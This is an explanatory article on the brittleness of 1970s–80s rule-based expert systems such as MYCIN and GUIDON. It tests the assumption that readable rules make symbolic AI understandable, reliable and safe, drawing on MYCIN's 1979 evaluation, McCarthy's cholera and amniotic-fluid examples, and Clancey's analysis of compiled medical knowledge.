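# Expert system brittleness and the assumption that symbolic AI is transparent and reliable

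## Rule-based expert systems and the belief that readable rules can be trusted

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist-level advice in a narrow field, such as choosing an antibiotic or configuring a computer order, using knowledge that its builders have written down. Most of the famous ones date from the 1970s and 1980s, and most stored their knowledge as if-then rules that a person could read. They belong to symbolic AI, which works by manipulating explicit symbols such as rules, facts and logical formulas. Neural networks, which now dominate the field, store what they have learned as large arrays of numbers.

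Expert systems began at Stanford University in the mid-1960s with DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of unknown organic compounds from laboratory measurements. MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections, grew out of it in the 1970s. In 1978 the Digital Equipment Corporation and a group at Carnegie Mellon University started work on R1, later called XCON, which checked and completed customers' orders for VAX computers. A commercial boom followed, with around a billion dollars invested in 1985 alone, according to Senator (2026) in *Implications for AI Research*.

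Much of the appeal of expert systems came from their readable rules. A physician who had never programmed could read one of MYCIN's rules and judge whether it was good medicine. This encouraged a broader belief that a system made of readable rules would be easy to understand and to correct, and would therefore deserve trust. People still hold this belief, although the expert system boom has ended.

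### How a rule-based system works

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book by MYCIN's builders, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts of the field, and the inference engine is the program that selects rules and applies them to the case at hand. Keeping them separate lets someone change the medical knowledge without changing the program. DENDRAL's builders had learned the value of this separation from working without it. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a later chapter of the same book, the earliest version of DENDRAL stored the atomic weight of carbon inside a function called WEIGHT, so a programmer had to change the function whenever a new element or isotope turned up.

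A production rule is an if-then statement that draws a conclusion, or takes an action, when its conditions hold. MYCIN came to have about 500 of them. A short one, RULE036, which van Melle prints in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, amounts to this:

> If the organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then the evidence suggests (0.6) that it is bacteroides.

The gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups, and bacteroides is a kind of bacterium common in the gut. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that MYCIN uses to represent how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a conclusion. It is not a probability, though its designers drew partly on probability theory. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes the calculation. Suppose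 the laboratory is certain of the stain and the shape, but the physician enters only 0.8 for growth without oxygen. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values, 0.8, multiplies it by the rule's 0.6 and records 0.48 in favor of bacteroides. If the lowest value were 0.2 or less, the rule would have no effect. Other rules may add evidence for or against the same conclusion, and MYCIN normally runs all of them unless one settles the question with certainty. If the total is between -0.2 and 0.2, MYCIN treats the question as open and asks the physician.

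A single rule does little. The engine gets its results by chaining rules together, so that the conclusion of one satisfies a condition of another. One of van Melle's sample consultations contains a chain of three, which in shortened form are:

1. If the infection and the organism are known, and the organism is causing significant disease, then it requires treatment (1.0, RULE090).
2. If the blood culture came from a sterile source and the organism is not a contaminant, then it is probably causing significant disease (0.9, RULE032).
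3. If the culture is of blood, the organism stains gram-positive, and the laboratory added penicillinase (an enzyme that destroys penicillin), then there is weak evidence that the organism is a contaminant (0.4, RULE039).

MYCIN uses backward chaining, which means it reasons from a goal back to the data needed to establish it. For example, to establish which organisms require treatment, it can use RULE090. One of that rule's conditions concerns significant disease, so the engine makes significant disease a new goal and retrieves RULE032. RULE032 has a condition about contamination, which leads to RULE039, and RULE039 has a condition about penicillinase that no other rule can establish. The program then prompts the physician to say whether penicillinase was added to the culture.

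If the physician typed WHY instead of answering the question, MYCIN displayed RULE039 and marked the conditions it had already established. A second WHY brought up RULE032, and a third brought up RULE090. The command HOW showed which rules had led to a conclusion. These explanations consisted of the same rules that the engine was running, so MYCIN needed no separate account of its reasoning for the user.

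Forward chaining starts from the data and draws whatever conclusions the rules allow. XCON began with a customer's order, and each rule that fired changed the stored description of the half-built computer, which made the conditions of further rules true. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give a typical rule in rough English: if the program is fitting a certain class of modules into a box and has already chosen which module to try, it should next check the panel space for another component. Often the conditions of several rules are met at once, and the engine needs a procedure, called conflict resolution, for picking which one to fire.

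In the 1970s and 1980s, knowledge engineers questioned specialists and turned their answers into rules for expert systems. *Knowledge Engineering* describes the routine at Stanford. The specialist proposed a rule, the engineer added it and reran old cases to check for errors, and the specialist then tried new cases until one went wrong. This work was slow and expensive, a problem that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

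### What the builders expected of readable rules

MYCIN's builders wanted physicians to be able to challenge its advice. Davis and his colleagues wrote in October 1975 that the program must not be a "black box", and gave this as perhaps the major reason they chose symbolic reasoning over a purely statistical method. They thought some earlier programs had been poorly received because users had to accept or reject the advice without being able to find out its basis. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, also held that both experts and non-experts would more readily accept a program that could explain its advice.

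Davis and colleagues gave three reasons why a display of rules should work as an explanation. Diagnosis consists largely of drawing conclusions from uncertain evidence, so if-then statements are a natural way to express it, and their display "should be comprehensible". Backward chaining rests on a form of inference that everybody uses: if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true. And the rules came from physicians who were trying to set down their own knowledge, so other physicians ought to recognize the thinking. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that it would be difficult to prove the claim "in any formal sense".

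Early in the project, the Stanford group tried to store its medical knowledge as a semantic network, a web of linked concepts. Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the physicians who supplied the expertise, found rules easier to understand, particularly because chained rules produced lines of reasoning that they could follow and criticize. This is decent evidence that rules suited the people writing them, but both physicians had been involved in the system from the start. An outsider reading several hundred finished rules may not find them as easy to understand.

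The builders expected separate rules to be easy to change as well. According to the 1975 report, each of MYCIN's rules was "completely modular and independent of the others". Rules never called one another directly, as parts of an ordinary program do, so a new rule could simply be "added to the pot". Because all the rules had the same rigid format, a program could also scan them for obvious contradictions. Van Melle wrote that people could add, delete or modify single rules "without drastically affecting the overall performance of the system". *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, traces the ambition to a 1958 paper by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy asked for programs that people could improve by telling them new facts instead of reprogramming them.

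The builders knew their approach had limits. The 1975 report lists its assumptions, including that specialists can express their knowledge as rules and that each conclusion depends on only a few factors at a time. Rules with more than about six conditions became hard to think about, and the intent of a few rules was "less than obvious to the naive user" even in English. By 1984 the builders had also qualified their original idea that a specialist could always write a new rule without looking at the existing ones.

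Expert system researchers did not treat readability as a substitute for performance. Buchanan's *Research on Expert Systems*, a 1981 Stanford report, distinguished expert systems from other AI programs by their utility, performance and transparency, listing transparency separately from getting the answer right. Transparency was meant to improve performance by making mistakes easier to find. *Knowledge Engineering* calls it a key idea because an expert system matures by small improvements, each of which requires someone to understand why the last version did well or badly on the test cases. Much of the useful criticism would come from people who knew the subject but nothing about the code.

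### The same belief in 2025 and 2026

Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, have revived the argument that readable rules can be trusted, because nobody can directly read the knowledge in these models' parameters. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that automate research, King (2026) praises the expert systems of the 1980s for reasons their builders would have recognized. Their knowledge was explicit, and people could inspect their reasoning and check their conclusions. King adds that these systems did not hallucinate, or make confident statements without any basis, provided that the encoded facts and rules were correct and the inference engine was sound, meaning that it drew only conclusions that followed from those facts and rules.

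That proviso matters because a sound engine draws true conclusions from true premises but cannot ensure that the premises are true. Soundness does not help with cases the rules do not cover, either. It is also unclear what "correct" means for a rule of thumb. Under RULE036, certain findings only suggest bacteroides, to a degree of 0.6, so the rule may be good medical guidance even when the organism turns out to be something else.

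King proposes that language models translate the claims in the scientific literature into formal statements. Logical reasoners and other tools would then check these statements for consistency and link them to their evidence, and people would review whatever remained unresolved. The result would be a new generation of expert systems with "trusted intelligent output". King concedes that the translation is still imperfect, especially where papers contain complex tables or leave conditions unstated, so he makes checking part of the design.

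Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and logic. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) describe the knowledge-based AI of the 1980s as "well-founded", though inefficient compared with deep learning. They expect symbolic descriptions backed by sound reasoning to help people interpret a system, question it and intervene when necessary.

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) state the case most carefully. They write that neurosymbolic models can typically count as "interpretable by design" if two conditions hold. The complexity of the symbolic reasoning must be bounded, presumably because nobody can follow a trace of unlimited length, and the symbols passed between the neural and symbolic parts must mean the same thing in both. A person can then trace which symbols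 produced a prediction, and how, and correct the wrong ones.

Readable rules can fail when the neural part of a system learns the wrong meanings for their symbols. Suppose a driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Since both call for the same action, the neural part may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, and the system will still make the right decisions. But if someone reuses the learned concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the vehicle will not stop for pedestrians it labels as red lights, even though its rules are readable and its logic is valid. Marra and colleagues point out that a model can thus provably satisfy its formal specification and still fail to do what the user intended.

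The older systems, in which a person supplied the symbols, also depended on what those symbols meant. One of MYCIN's questions was whether the patient was a "compromised host", with alcoholism and sickle-cell disease among the examples. The rules behind that question worked as intended only if the physician at the keyboard applied the term to the same patients as the specialist who wrote the rules would have.

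Senator, also writing in 2026, takes a less favorable view of expert systems and lists brittleness first among the limitations that gave them a reputation as a failed technology. At or beyond the boundary of their knowledge, Senator writes, their results were "unreliable at best". John McCarthy, who had wanted programs that take advice, made the same complaint about MYCIN. Readable rules do not obviously help with this problem. Bobrow and colleagues noted in 1986 that the explicit representations of knowledge in systems like MYCIN "often do not specify the limitations of that knowledge".

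### From readable to safe in five claims

The belief is a chain of four inferences: people can inspect the rules, so they can understand the system, so they will find its errors, so it will be reliable, so it will be safe. Few of its defenders assert the whole chain at once, and any one inference might fail while the others hold. Identifying which one fails requires fixed definitions of terms such as "understand" and "reliable".

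A system is *inspectable* if people can read its parts. RULE036 passes, since a microbiologist can check it against a textbook in a minute.

A rule-based system is *comprehensible* if a person can work out from its parts what the whole will do. Someone who comprehends MYCIN could predict which patients would get a different drug if the certainty factor in RULE036 were changed from 0.6 to 0.9.

Readable rules let people look for errors, but they don't guarantee that anyone will find them. A reviewer may spot a wrong dose in a written rule, but a missing rule is harder to notice because there is nothing to read.

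A system is *reliable* if it gives correct answers across the range of cases it is used on. For MYCIN, that would mean giving correct answers for the next several hundred patients on a ward, including those who resemble none of the test cases.

An expert system is *safe* if its errors are prevented or caught before they do serious harm. A mediocre dosing program may be safe when a pharmacist checks every prescription, but a program that is right 999 times in 1,000 is unsafe if the one wrong dose is lethal and goes straight to the patient.

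Half a century of experience with rule-based systems has tested each of these inferences. Attempts to teach from MYCIN's rules and to extend them, along with experience of XCON's thousands of rules, help show whether reading the individual rules leads to understanding the whole system. Cases of hospital alert rules silently failing provide evidence on whether anyone finds the errors, as do controlled experiments that psychologists and computer scientists have run with volunteers. MYCIN's trials against human specialists provide evidence on reliability. The difference between a reliable system and a safe one is clearest where machines have checked the rules, in fields including cancer treatment and mathematical proof.

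## How well MYCIN advised within its field, and where it failed

MYCIN advised physicians who had to choose antibiotics before the laboratory could identify the bacterium. In the first day or two of a severe infection, the evidence rarely points to one organism, so the physician "covers for" several by choosing drugs that work against the most likely candidates and any less likely one that would be dangerous to miss. Covering for too few may leave the real cause untreated, but each extra drug exposes the patient to side effects and further infections.

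*Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN's knowledge base had 450 rules, slightly fewer than the usual round figure of 500, and about 1,000 additional facts in tables. The program chose among 120 organisms, but rules linked only 25 of them directly to evidence. It identified the rest from tables or the results of earlier cultures.

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, in the builders' 1984 book, reproduces a consultation about a real patient, a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis (inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord). A smear of his spinal fluid showed no organisms. MYCIN asked 43 questions, including whether he lived in a crowded environment, had lost his spleen or had serious burns. Some questions required several laboratory results at once. It then named four bacteria to cover, recommended ampicillin and gentamicin with exact doses,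 and warned against mixing the two in one bottle. When the user ruled out ampicillin, MYCIN offered penicillin instead. Consultations usually took 50 or 60 questions, and the number rose as the knowledge base grew.

### The blinded test of 1979

MYCIN did well in an earlier evaluation on bloodstream infections, but the results were hard to interpret because the judges were not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore did not tell the judges which prescriptions came from MYCIN and which came from people.

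A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with at most three viral cases. A summary of each case gave the patient's history, examination and laboratory results up to the start of treatment. The researchers ran MYCIN unchanged on these summaries and gave the same summaries to five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, an infectious disease fellow, a resident and a medical student. All eight could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. With the treatment the county hospital had actually given, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

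Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They received the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. For each case, each specialist wrote their own recommendation, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. With ten cases, ten prescribers and eight specialists, there were 800 ratings. The table counts both equivalent prescriptions and acceptable alternatives as acceptable.

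| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
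| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 65%, and the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. The evaluators disagreed with one another so often that nobody could have come near 100%. MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report shows that the ten prescribers did not all do equally well (p < 0.01), but the student's poor score may account for much of that, and the test does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. In 1984, MYCIN's builders concluded only that outside experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than they disagreed with Stanford's specialists.

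The program's thoroughness seems to have helped. Five of the seven missed organisms in the table come from a case of tuberculous meningitis, for which human prescribers chose ineffective drugs or none. Yu and colleagues point out that a week of headaches and other neurological symptoms before admission was a subtle clue to tuberculosis, and that a program always checks for a rare disease once someone has put it in the knowledge base. The physicians who had treated the ten patients also missed no organisms, but they did so by prescribing heavily. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

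MYCIN's advice did not get majority approval from the evaluators in three cases, and in all three it had prescribed penicillin alone. For a case of meningococcal meningitis, four evaluators also prescribed penicillin, but the other four rated penicillin alone unacceptable and wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism. For an infection with group B *Streptococcus*, most evaluators chose ampicillin and gentamicin, and for *Listeria* most chose some combination of two drugs. Penicillin would have been effective against the organism eventually found in each of these patients. The dispute was about how broadly to treat while the cause was still unknown. MYCIN's therapy program tried to keep the number of drugs down, and some evaluators preferred broader coverage.

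Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases their main limitation. They said tests on several hundred other cases had confirmed MYCIN's competence, but gave no figures. More cases of the same kind would still have left much untested. Every patient had infectious meningitis, so the test included nothing outside MYCIN's field. Someone had already examined the patients and organized the findings into a summary, which is much of the work of diagnosis. A tired physician entering observations might have given MYCIN worse information. No patient was treated on MYCIN's advice, so there were no outcomes to compare.

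Yu and colleagues wrote that their data "demonstrate the program's reliability". The data do show this for difficult meningitis cases with good write-ups. Reliability on a hospital ward would also depend on the other patients physicians consulted the program about.

The evaluators saw only MYCIN's prescriptions, so the readability of its rules did not affect their judgments. The builders had tried to judge the knowledge base by analyzing the rules, but *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that this was not sufficient and that running cases was the best test they found. They also said that no one could prove MYCIN's conclusions correct, because rules of thumb are not guaranteed to be right.

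### Cholera, amniotic fluid and a new bacterium

John McCarthy tried MYCIN on the kind of case that the 1979 test left out. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) described expert systems as "brittle", meaning that they are hard to adapt to work their designers did not plan for and "usually don't recognize their own limitations". He attributed both faults to a lack of common sense. The first makes a program expensive to develop further, and the second could hurt a patient because the program keeps giving advice outside the area where its advice is good.

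McCarthy's best example is cholera. Given a patient with the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before that. Cholera kills through loss of fluid, and MYCIN had no advice about fluids.

McCarthy traced the failure to the program's ontology, the kinds of things it can hold information about. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, he adds that MYCIN made no prognosis. Its rules led from the findings to a recommended treatment without representing what the treatment would do, so a physician could not ask what would happen if the patient took penicillin. To handle cholera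 properly, a program would have to represent the antibiotic killing the bacteria while the damaged intestine lost fluid. McCarthy regarded representing such simultaneous processes as a major unsolved problem for AI in general.

MYCIN did have a notice about its scope. In June 1978, a user who asked how to treat pneumococcal pneumonia learned that the program could treat bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), meningitis and cystitis (a bladder infection). It would treat all other infections like bacteremia, because its knowledge base was incomplete. This was honest, and more than one would expect from McCarthy's description. But it also means that MYCIN gave advice even on infections it had no rules for.

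Someone who read the rules one at a time, checking each for accuracy, would probably not have found the problem with cholera, because tetracycline was a sensible drug to use against the bacterium. The reader would have had to ask what else a cholera patient needs, and then notice that the knowledge base did not cover it. An experienced physician might do that for cholera, but would have to do it again for every other disease that a user might enter.

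The second example shows even more plainly how hard it is to find gaps by reading the program. McCarthy told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the liquid that surrounds a fetus in the womb, and the program accepted this. MYCIN's builders reported the incident and said McCarthy had done it "maliciously", but they admitted that users without medical training, including one of the book's authors, had run into similar bugs through ignorance.

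MYCIN contained a rule stating that a male patient is not pregnant, which its builders had added to stop the program from pursuing pointless lines of questioning about men. But nothing in the program connected pregnancy with amniotic fluid. Someone reading the rules could easily have found the one about men and pregnancy and concluded that the program would not make this sort of mistake.

In his working notes, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), McCarthy dismissed the bug as irrelevant to MYCIN's use, since "the user presumably knows better", but he was more interested in how to correct it. A programmer would have to read at least part of the program, modify some rules and add another, while a person would only need to be told that amniotic fluid is found only in pregnant females. McCarthy had been asking since 1958 for programs that could be corrected this way, and readable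 rules had not yet made that possible.

His third example concerns bacteria that were new to medicine. Scientists came to understand *Legionella*, the cause of Legionnaires' disease, only after MYCIN was complete. According to McCarthy, a user who entered a new bacterium received the reply "unrecognized response". The program gave this reply because it worked from a fixed list of organisms. The builders knew that their method needed such a list. They said that a suitable problem should have a limited vocabulary that still covered everything users would have to describe, but the vocabulary of infectious disease keeps growing.

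Unlike the other two gaps, this one would have been obvious to a reader, because anyone who had heard of *Legionella* could have checked the 120 names and seen that it was missing. The failure is also less dangerous than the one with cholera, because a physician who suspects the new organism and types its name finds out immediately that MYCIN cannot help. If nobody suspected it, MYCIN would have considered only the organisms on its list, and the physician would have had no warning that the right answer was not among them.

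### Who supplies the common sense

McCarthy noted that MYCIN had no information that people have bodies, that illness can lead to death, or that people wish to avoid dying. He wondered whether such facts could be irrelevant to medical advice. The 1979 results suggest that a program can do without them on ordinary cases in its field. McCarthy gave the likely reason, which is that the doctors who provided MYCIN's knowledge had already considered what the treatments would do. Their common sense shaped the rules for the cases they had in mind, but the program had only their conclusions, so it could not apply that common sense to cases they had not thought about. Later researchers tried to write down the missing everyday knowledge on a large scale, most ambitiously in the Cyc project.

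McCarthy judged MYCIN less harshly than his examples might suggest. He thought it did reasonably well "provided the user has common sense and understands the program's limitations". In a discussion recorded in *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, a questioner suggested that a patient is safe only if at least two of the three parties (the program, the physician and the patient) have common sense. McCarthy answered that with MYCIN the physician is supposed to supply it. He said it was "not clear in the MYCIN case" whether the program needed some too.

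This argument is about safety more than reliability. It holds that MYCIN may give bad advice outside its field, but a competent physician will catch it. That seems right for the amniotic fluid bug, since a physician would hardly enter amniotic fluid for a man except by mistake. The cholera case is harder because the information entered is sensible and the advice is correct but incomplete, so the physician has to notice that something is missing. McCarthy expected physicians to know that the diarrhea needed treatment, and most surely would.

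Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN would be most valuable to practicing physicians with limited experience of a particular infection. These physicians are also the least likely to notice an omission in advice about that infection. Typing WHY would not have revealed the omission, because the command displayed only rules the program had.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN's builders at Stanford had always intended to test it on hospital wards, but the trial never took place. Their grant application of October 1973 proposed a program that would give good advice and that physicians would find acceptable. In late 1978 the group stopped developing MYCIN but kept it for demonstrations and student projects. Its medical knowledge soon went out of date as new antibiotics appeared.

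*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book, gives the builders' fullest explanation of why they did not test MYCIN clinically. They wrote that MYCIN was already in working order and that a test would have taken relatively little extra effort, but they expected physicians to reject the system for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its decisions.

One was the time a consultation took. A physician considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to dozens of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When MYCIN's computer was busy, there were long pauses between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Telephoning a specialist was far easier. Physicians also could not enter an important fact at the start, but had to wait for the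 relevant question.

Some of this inconvenience came from an early decision. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* recounts that the group first planned a program to monitor physicians' prescriptions and warn them about bad ones, using data from the pharmacy, clinical laboratory and bacteriology computers. A program that asked the physician for the data was attractive partly because it avoided connecting the three computers, but physicians would have had to enter the data themselves.

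The group also doubted that physicians wanted the help. It had found good evidence that physicians often chose antibiotics badly, but most physicians seemed satisfied with their own choices.

Hardware and funding were further obstacles. MYCIN needed Interlisp, a version of the programming language LISP, which ran on computers that hospital wards and doctors' offices did not have. Moving the program to smaller machines would have meant rewriting it, which the researchers had little wish to do. Government agencies with clinical interests wanted finished products, while the group believed that both the medicine and the AI still needed research. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the AI side of the work received funding. Two of the physicians who had supplied MYCIN's medical knowledge, Axline and Yu, were also leaving Stanford when the program needed rules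 for other infections. The builders judged that the program, as it stood, covered too narrow an area to be worth its cost to a physician.

MYCIN's developers concluded that a program's performance and its acceptability are separate. They had first believed that if they built an excellent program for an important problem, others would get people to use it, but by 1984 they called this belief naive.

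In a survey the MYCIN group began in 1980, physicians rated the ability to explain advice as the most important requirement for such a program. MYCIN could explain its advice, but its builders still expected physicians to reject it. The group's next system, ONCOCIN, helped manage chemotherapy for cancer patients. It needed only five to seven minutes at the terminal and replaced a form that physicians would otherwise have filled in by hand. It went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. The comparison is loose because ONCOCIN had a narrower and better documented task, but it suggests that inconvenience had been a large part of the problem with MYCIN.

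Brittleness was a smaller part of MYCIN's failure. McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers. Some said it would be fine if someone kept the knowledge up to date. Others said MYCIN was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it had no way to detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that the second group were partly repeating a programmers' prejudice that users are idiots. The builders' own account hardly mentions the danger of a program that cannot detect its limitations. It does mention how much work remained before MYCIN could cover other infections, which fits the first half of McCarthy's definition of brittleness, that a program is difficult to extend beyond its original scope.

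MYCIN's builders gave up the ward trial before the program could give confident advice in practice on cases it was not built for. Nobody therefore found out how often physicians would have used it outside its field, or how often they would have noticed they were doing so. If brittleness means that kind of failure, the popular story that it kept MYCIN out of hospitals is mostly wrong.

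## GUIDON and the medical reasoning missing from MYCIN's rules

MYCIN's builders had hoped it would teach as well as advise. In 1974 one of them, Edward Shortliffe, thought medical students would quite likely make up a large share of its regular users and could learn by asking it for advice and then for the reasons. William Clancey, who joined the project in January 1975, later built a teaching program called GUIDON on top of MYCIN's rules. GUIDON didn't teach as well as the group expected, and Clancey's work to find out why produced the most detailed study of what a reader can and cannot learn from the rules.

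### How MYCIN answered WHY, HOW and WHY NOT

While MYCIN worked, it kept a stack of goals, with the main question at the top and the question on the physician's screen at the bottom. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article called "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System", gives an example from a meningitis case. The program had just asked its 23rd question, whether the patient was a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defenses against infection. The stack at that moment looked like this:

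| Goal | Rule that led to the next goal down |
|---|---|
| Which organisms are causing the meningitis? | RULE543: if the meningitis is bacterial, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4) and two other bacteria |
| Has the patient received corticosteroids? | RULE395: if the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids |
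| Is the patient immunosuppressed? | RULE343: if the patient is not a compromised host, the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed |
| Is the patient a compromised host? | None: MYCIN asks the physician |

Successive WHYs "unwind the goal stack", as *Major Lessons from This Work* puts it, each displaying the rule one row further up.

The physician answered no, and MYCIN worked back up the table. It concluded that the patient was not immunosuppressed and therefore had not received corticosteroids, so RULE543 did not apply. HOW traced these steps in reverse, from a conclusion to its grounds. When the user later asked how MYCIN had concluded that the patient had not received steroids, it cited RULE395 and question 23. Sometimes the grounds were an answer the user had typed. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation in which someone asked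 how MYCIN had established that an organism was gram-negative. It replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question. A physician who had pressed the wrong key could find the mistake this way.

WHY NOT questions were harder, because the stack and the record of the consultation covered only what the program had done. If a physician expected streptococcus and MYCIN had never seriously considered it, the record might contain nothing to display. MYCIN had to search its knowledge base for every rule that could have concluded streptococcus, then work out why each had not done so. In the example Scott and colleagues give, the only such rule, RULE033, required a round organism, and MYCIN had already recorded this one as rod-shaped. The programmers had to write separate procedures for these answers that took account of how the inference engine worked, including the ways a rule could fail or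 never be tried.

All these answers accurately described what the program did, but they could still be puzzling. Corticosteroids suppress the immune system, so a physician would expect the reasoning to go from the drug to the weakened defenses. RULE395 goes the other way, and a reader might wonder why MYCIN did not just ask about steroids. The rule was probably meant to reduce the number of questions. Clancey describes similar rules that let one broad question, such as whether the patient has had surgery, make narrower ones unnecessary. MYCIN displayed such a shortcut in the same format as a rule about what causes meningitis.

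### Teaching from the rules

*Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, the chapter of the 1984 book that introduces GUIDON, reports that the group first thought MYCIN's rules and tables would provide enough material for teaching. A tutor would also need to know how to teach, for example how to carry on a dialogue and judge what a student already knew, so the group wrote about 200 tutoring rules and kept them separate from the medical ones.

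In a GUIDON session, the student acted as the consultant. Clancey explains in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* that the program drew on a library of more than 100 physician-approved cases. It gave the student the patient's age, sex and race and some laboratory reports, and the student asked for whatever else seemed relevant and proposed diagnoses. MYCIN had already solved the case, so GUIDON could compare the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's and comment on the differences. Typically only about 20% of MYCIN's 450 rules contributed to a solution. Hundreds of others failed because a condition was false, and GUIDON had to determine which of these failed rules the student should have considered.

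GUIDON could tell students that they had departed from MYCIN's reasoning but could not give them useful advice about what to do next. MYCIN often asked for test results in an arbitrary order, so a student who used a different order had not necessarily made a mistake. In August 1978 John Seely Brown, a pioneer of tutoring programs, asked the group what expertise GUIDON was supposed to teach. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction* paraphrases him as saying that there must be some "glue" beyond the chain of inferences, and asking "What makes a rule click?" Students had to learn more than 400 rules without an explanation of how they fitted together.

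By 1984 the builders had written that their assumption about teaching "turned out to be false", and that the problem had never come up in their years developing MYCIN. This is understandable, since the people who wrote and debugged the rules already knew the medicine behind them and could fill in what was missing without noticing. The builders reached their conclusion by studying GUIDON's dialogues and the rules. That is good evidence that the rules lacked things a teacher needs, but it doesn't measure how much less the students learned.

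### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

Clancey had met the difficulty much earlier, as a newcomer. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he recalls writing an essay in April 1975 on why one of MYCIN's simplest rules was so hard to understand. In the 1983 version, the rule is that MYCIN should not prescribe tetracycline to a patient under 8 years old. Clancey knew what every word meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

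The reasoning behind it has several steps:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to minerals in the child's growing bones, a process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discolored.
4. This is an undesirable change to the body.
5. So the physician should not give the drug.

The rule keeps only the first and last steps. Clancey calls such knowledge "compiled". The middle steps are the same for almost every patient, so a physician does not need to go through them each time. The experts were not withholding these steps. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, many could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through.

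The missing steps matter when a case is unusual. A person who knows that the rule protects a child's teeth can break it when an infection may be fatal. If they knew only the rule, they couldn't tell whether breaking it would stain the child's teeth or kill the child. Clancey gives a second example, in which meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus from California's San Joaquin Valley, appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been to the valley, because freak winds had carried the fungus there. Making sense of these cases requires an understanding of how the disease spreads, which a program lacks if it has only associations between findings and diagnoses.

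Adding the missing steps as further rules would not have been a simple fix. Every step can itself be broken down further, and explaining chelation soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. How far an explanation should go depends on what the reader already knows, and MYCIN had no way to distinguish a student from a specialist. Clancey also doubted that a program built on chains of causes would diagnose well. Physicians often cannot observe the intermediate steps of an infection. They work out how the bacteria entered the body after making the diagnosis, to check that everything fits.

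Some rules needed less explanation than the tetracycline rule. RULE036, the rule about bacteroides, identifies an organism by its properties, and the rule that a male patient is not pregnant is a plain fact about the world. Clancey thought it was enough to tell the reader what kind of rule each of these was, but MYCIN did not record even that. Rules based on causes were harder to explain. In one of them, a white blood cell count below 2.5 is evidence for *E. coli* (0.75) and two other bacteria. A shortage of white cells weakens the patient's defenses, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. The rule omits this explanation, and the knowledge base did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

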